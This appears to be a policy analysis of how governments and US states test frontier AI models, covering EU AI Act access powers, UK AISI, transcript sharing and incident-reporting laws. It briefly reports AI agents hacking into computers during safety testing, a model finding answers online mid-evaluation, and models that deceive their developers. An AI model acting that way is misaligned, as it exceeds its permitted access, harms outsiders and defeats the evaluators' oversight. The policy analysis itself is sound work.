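The European Commission, the EU's executive, also had to negotiate for access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI offered the EU its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Next Web reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. By then Mythos 5 was about three months old and Anthropic had already replaced it. ENISA could learn what European companies might face from a model of that kind, but its findings came too late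 to influence the launch.

The EU has a much stronger legal position than Britain. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, demand access to it, and fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can use them only to check whether a company is obeying the Act or to investigate a serious risk, so it is not guaranteed access to every model before launch. The Act also covers only models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission would have had difficulty demanding access to Mythos 5.1, which was offered only to organisations in the United States.

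Those who want Britain to make testing compulsory face the same difficulty. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". A British law could have required Anthropic to submit Opus 5.5 before selling it in Britain, but it would have had much less effect on a model that no British customer could buy. If the US government also prohibited the company from sharing a model, as its export controls did in June, Anthropic would have to disobey one of the two governments or stay out of the British market, and it would probably stay out.

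The AI Act provides for mutual recognition only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The EU can make an agreement with another country that lets that country's assessors check these systems for the European market. The Act has no equivalent provision for general-purpose models, which the safety institutes have concentrated on.

### Why a government may want its own test

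Even a government that thinks the American tests are good may have reasons to run some of its own.

Secrecy can make it hard for one authority to accept another's test. British intelligence agencies know about weaknesses in British systems that they would not want to describe to a foreign tester, let alone to a company. American agencies have the same problem with American systems, so they may be able to send an ally a conclusion but not the evidence for it. The ally would find a conclusion such as "low risk" hard to use without knowing what kind of attacker the testers assumed, or how many attempts they allowed.

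Countries also differ in what they need to protect. An American test on a simulated American company network gives little information about software that only British hospitals use. Narayan said two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots, and he set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks. American evaluators would have had no particular reason to look for British weaknesses. A government that relied on English results would also miss effects like the one the Canadian institute found in Farsi.

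Authorities may also distrust each other's tests, even without suspecting bad faith. CAISI's official duties include promoting American dominance of international standards. The NSA, which decides which models the US framework covers, also spies on foreign governments. An ally might wonder whether the NSA would report every flaw that a model found or keep some for its own use. Nobody has shown that the NSA has withheld flaws in this way from an AI test, but no institute has allowed the kind of outside inspection that reassured the FDA about European regulators.

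The quality of the testers cannot explain why the United States should always test first. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If governments accepted tests based only on the tester's ability, the United States would have good reason to rely on British results for much of the unclassified work.

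Finally, an authority may have a legal duty to decide for itself. The Commission has to enforce the AI Act and could not fulfil that duty just by citing an American agency's approval. UK AISI has no such duty, because Britain has no law on frontier models. It is therefore freer than the Commission to accept a foreign test, but has less power to insist on access if no foreign test is offered.

These reasons justify different amounts of extra work. Differences in language and infrastructure call for additional tests, but not for repeating the American ones. A government that only distrusts how a foreign institute works could check a sample of its results. If the institute scored 20 of 100 tasks wrongly, checking ten of the 100 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If the check involves rerunning the tasks, each must be run several times, because single attempts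 are unreliable.

However, the second institute needs the model to rerun even ten tasks, and Britain lacked it in September. An institute without the model can still check some things if the first institute shares its transcripts, the full records of what the model did. Reading them could reveal a scoring mistake, or a run in which the model found the answer online. Allies could agree to exchange transcripts even when they cannot agree on access to the model, although some transcripts would contain working attacks.

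### The developers' case against more testers

Each additional tester is another place from which a secret could leak. If each institute had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking something important about an unreleased model, giving ten of them access would carry a risk of almost 10%. Testers often need access to a version of the model with its safeguards off, though they would not need a copy of it. A hacker who stole the login details could find that version very useful for as long as the login worked.

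Hacking tests can also harm outsiders. Anthropic said that the July incident at UK AISI showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate such agents safely, and that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic did not publicly connect the incident with its decision on Mythos 5.1 a month later. The incident is an argument for requiring every tester, at home or abroad, to meet the same security rules before it gets a model. It would not have been a good reason to exclude only the British, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar break-ins during their own testing.

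The White House's stated reason is stronger. A new model may find flaws in software that American agencies use, and the agencies would like to fix those flaws before more people have a tool that can exploit them. This could justify a head start of a few weeks. But British agencies use much of the same software and remain exposed while they wait, and UK AISI is an unlikely source of attacks on the American government.

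Developers' other concern is time. The US framework allows the government up to 30 days with a model before it goes to trusted partners. If UK AISI then needed two weeks, the two reviews would take up to 44 days in sequence, but no more than 30 if they ran at the same time. If nine other institutes each took two weeks in turn, the whole process could take more than five months. A company will not hold back a model for that long. If the US government insists on going first, most other governments will get a new model after its launch, regardless of their agreements.

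Parallel testing would remove most of that delay. It would not satisfy an official who wants American systems repaired first, but the institutes could promise to keep their findings secret until the repairs were finished. Developers would still have to answer questions from several teams at once during the busiest weeks before a launch.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states cannot use export controls to block one another's access to a model, and their laws on frontier AI are much more alike than the positions of the UK, the EU and the US federal government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

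The three laws' evaluation requirements overlap so much that one set of tests can serve all of them. None creates a state laboratory to test models or sets a score that a model must reach. California makes large developers publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and stating how far outside evaluators took part. New York rewrote its law to follow California's closely, so a company can test a model once and use the results in each state. It can use much of the same work in Europe, where the Code of Practice normally calls for independent evaluators to examine the most capable models.

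Incident reports are harder to combine. California allows a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. A company could send both states the report it writes for New York's deadline, but after three days it may not yet know what went wrong, so it would probably have to send an update. The states would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. California's definition deals mainly with deaths, injuries and models that deceive their own developers, so a company might not have to report a break-in to another company's computers if nobody was physically hurt.

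From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. A company could show the auditor's report to officials in California or New York, but it would not replace any audit there, because neither state's law requires one. Developers would save money later if more states introduced audits and accepted the same auditor. California set standards for verification organisations in September 2026, and Illinois could agree to recognise firms that meet them. If each state instead approved its own auditors, a developer might have to pay several firms to read the same documents.

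### Whether a state will accept a federal test

In 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat an agreement with CAISI as compliance with state law. SB 53 has a much narrower provision, which covers incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, even if that means reporting only to the federal government. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law, so the state can still fine it.

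This provision is a real form of recognition, and it avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's proposal because a company must meet a standard and the state keeps its power to enforce it. According to The Straits Times, President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If that becomes a written rule strict enough for California, the provision could let a developer satisfy both governments with one report.

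The provision does not extend to evaluations. The states have no test of their own for a federal test to replace. A developer could still write a federal test into its published framework, and California could then penalise the company for skipping it. The state could not penalise the company for a poor result unless the framework also said what the company would do about one.

If a state such as California introduced its own test, it would have to decide whether the federal test was as strict before accepting it as a substitute. It could not judge that at present, because the White House has refused to release even the unclassified framework for its reviews.
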